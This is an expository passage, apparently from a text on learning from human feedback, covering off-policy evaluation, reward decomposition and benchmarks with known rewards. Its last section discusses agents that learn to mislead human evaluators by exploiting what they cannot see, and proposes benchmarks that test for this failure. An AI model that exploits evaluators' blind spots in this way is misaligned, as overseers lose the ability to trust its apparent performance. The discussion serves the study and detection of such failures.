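All these procedures require running the finished agent, which may be unsafe when it controls a medical device. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates how well a new policy would do from episodes that another policy has already produced. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao et al., 2023) adapts this method to predict the rating a person would give at the end of an episode. (Neither is the Gao of the 2022 overoptimisation study.) A formula supplies the training reward, and people's ratings are used only for evaluation, which reverses the usual benchmark and keeps the two signals separate.

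The basic method is importance sampling. Let $b$ be the policy that produced the $N$ logged episodes, $\pi$ the new policy and $G_i$ the rating of episode $i$. The estimate is

$$\hat G=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i G_i,\qquad \omega_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

An episode gets more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to take the same actions. This causes a problem because the weights multiply over time. Suppose an episode has ten steps with two possible actions each. The logging policy chooses at random, and the new policy picks one action 90% of the time. An episode with that action at every step gets a weight of $1.8^{10}\approx357$, but only one in 1,024 logged episodes fits this description. By the usual approximation, a thousand logged episodes give about as much information as seven episodes run with the new policy.

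A patient or student gives one rating for the whole episode. Having a reward at every step usually reduces the variance of the estimate, which can then weight each reward only by the actions taken up to that point. Gao and colleagues therefore train a network to divide the rating into a reward for each step, so that the discounted rewards add up to the rating. Many divisions satisfy this condition, so the method also encodes each situation as a point in an abstract space and favours divisions in which nearby points get rewards that reflect the ratings of their episodes. Any standard off-policy method can then use these rewards.

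Gao and colleagues tested their method for estimating human ratings on electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, a tutoring program for computer science students and a simulated question-answering task. They report that its estimates were significantly more accurate than those of standard methods. The tests included cases where the reward formula used in training was only loosely related to people's ratings, which is where a separate estimate of the ratings is most useful.

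The estimate can fail if the new policy takes actions that $b$ never took, because no logged episode contains their consequences and any estimate of their value is a guess based on other situations. The rewards for each step are also guesses, since nobody observed them. And if patients rate a treatment highly because it feels pleasant, an accurate forecast of their ratings won't show that it doesn't work. Off-policy evaluation is best for deciding which policies deserve a careful trial, and it needs an independent measure of the outcome wherever one exists.

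### What a benchmark with a known reward can predict

In the DeepMind results, agents trained on human feedback beat agents trained only by imitation at all four model sizes, both on the scripted probes and when people judged the 162 scenarios. The probes therefore predicted which of these two methods people would prefer, but they did not predict the poor human ratings of the agent trained on the probes' own rewards. A known reward may predict human judgement well only while no agent trains on it, which is a practical reason to withhold it.

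A benchmark is also useful for finding faults with little effort. Milani and colleagues added a fifth task to BASALT, obtaining a diamond shovel, in which the agent earns a reward for each new item it needs along the way. Developers can use this task to test changes quickly, whereas the 2022 judging took 273 hours of human work. An algorithm that can't recover a simple reward from thousands of correct labels is unlikely to do better with a few hundred human ones, unless it relies on people judging clips differently from the simulated teacher. But the shovel task doesn't test whether an agent can match the style of a village, so the BASALT rules still require human judges for the final evaluation.

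The usual benchmark can't predict whether an agent will learn to mislead people, because its simulated teacher's feedback is computed from the true reward and so can't be swayed by behavior that only looks good. A high true return on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that the method is safe from the failure Wen and colleagues found.

Experimenters can build that failure into a benchmark by giving the simulated teacher less information than the scorer. For the robot hand, the teacher could compare clips by how close the hand appears to the object in the camera image, while the scorer uses the real distance. If the agent improves by the teacher's measure but not by the scorer's, it has exploited the limited view. Experimenters could compare several methods this way without recruiting anyone. But to limit the teacher's information realistically, they first have to study what people miss,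 as Wen and colleagues did when they counted the tests that programmers write.
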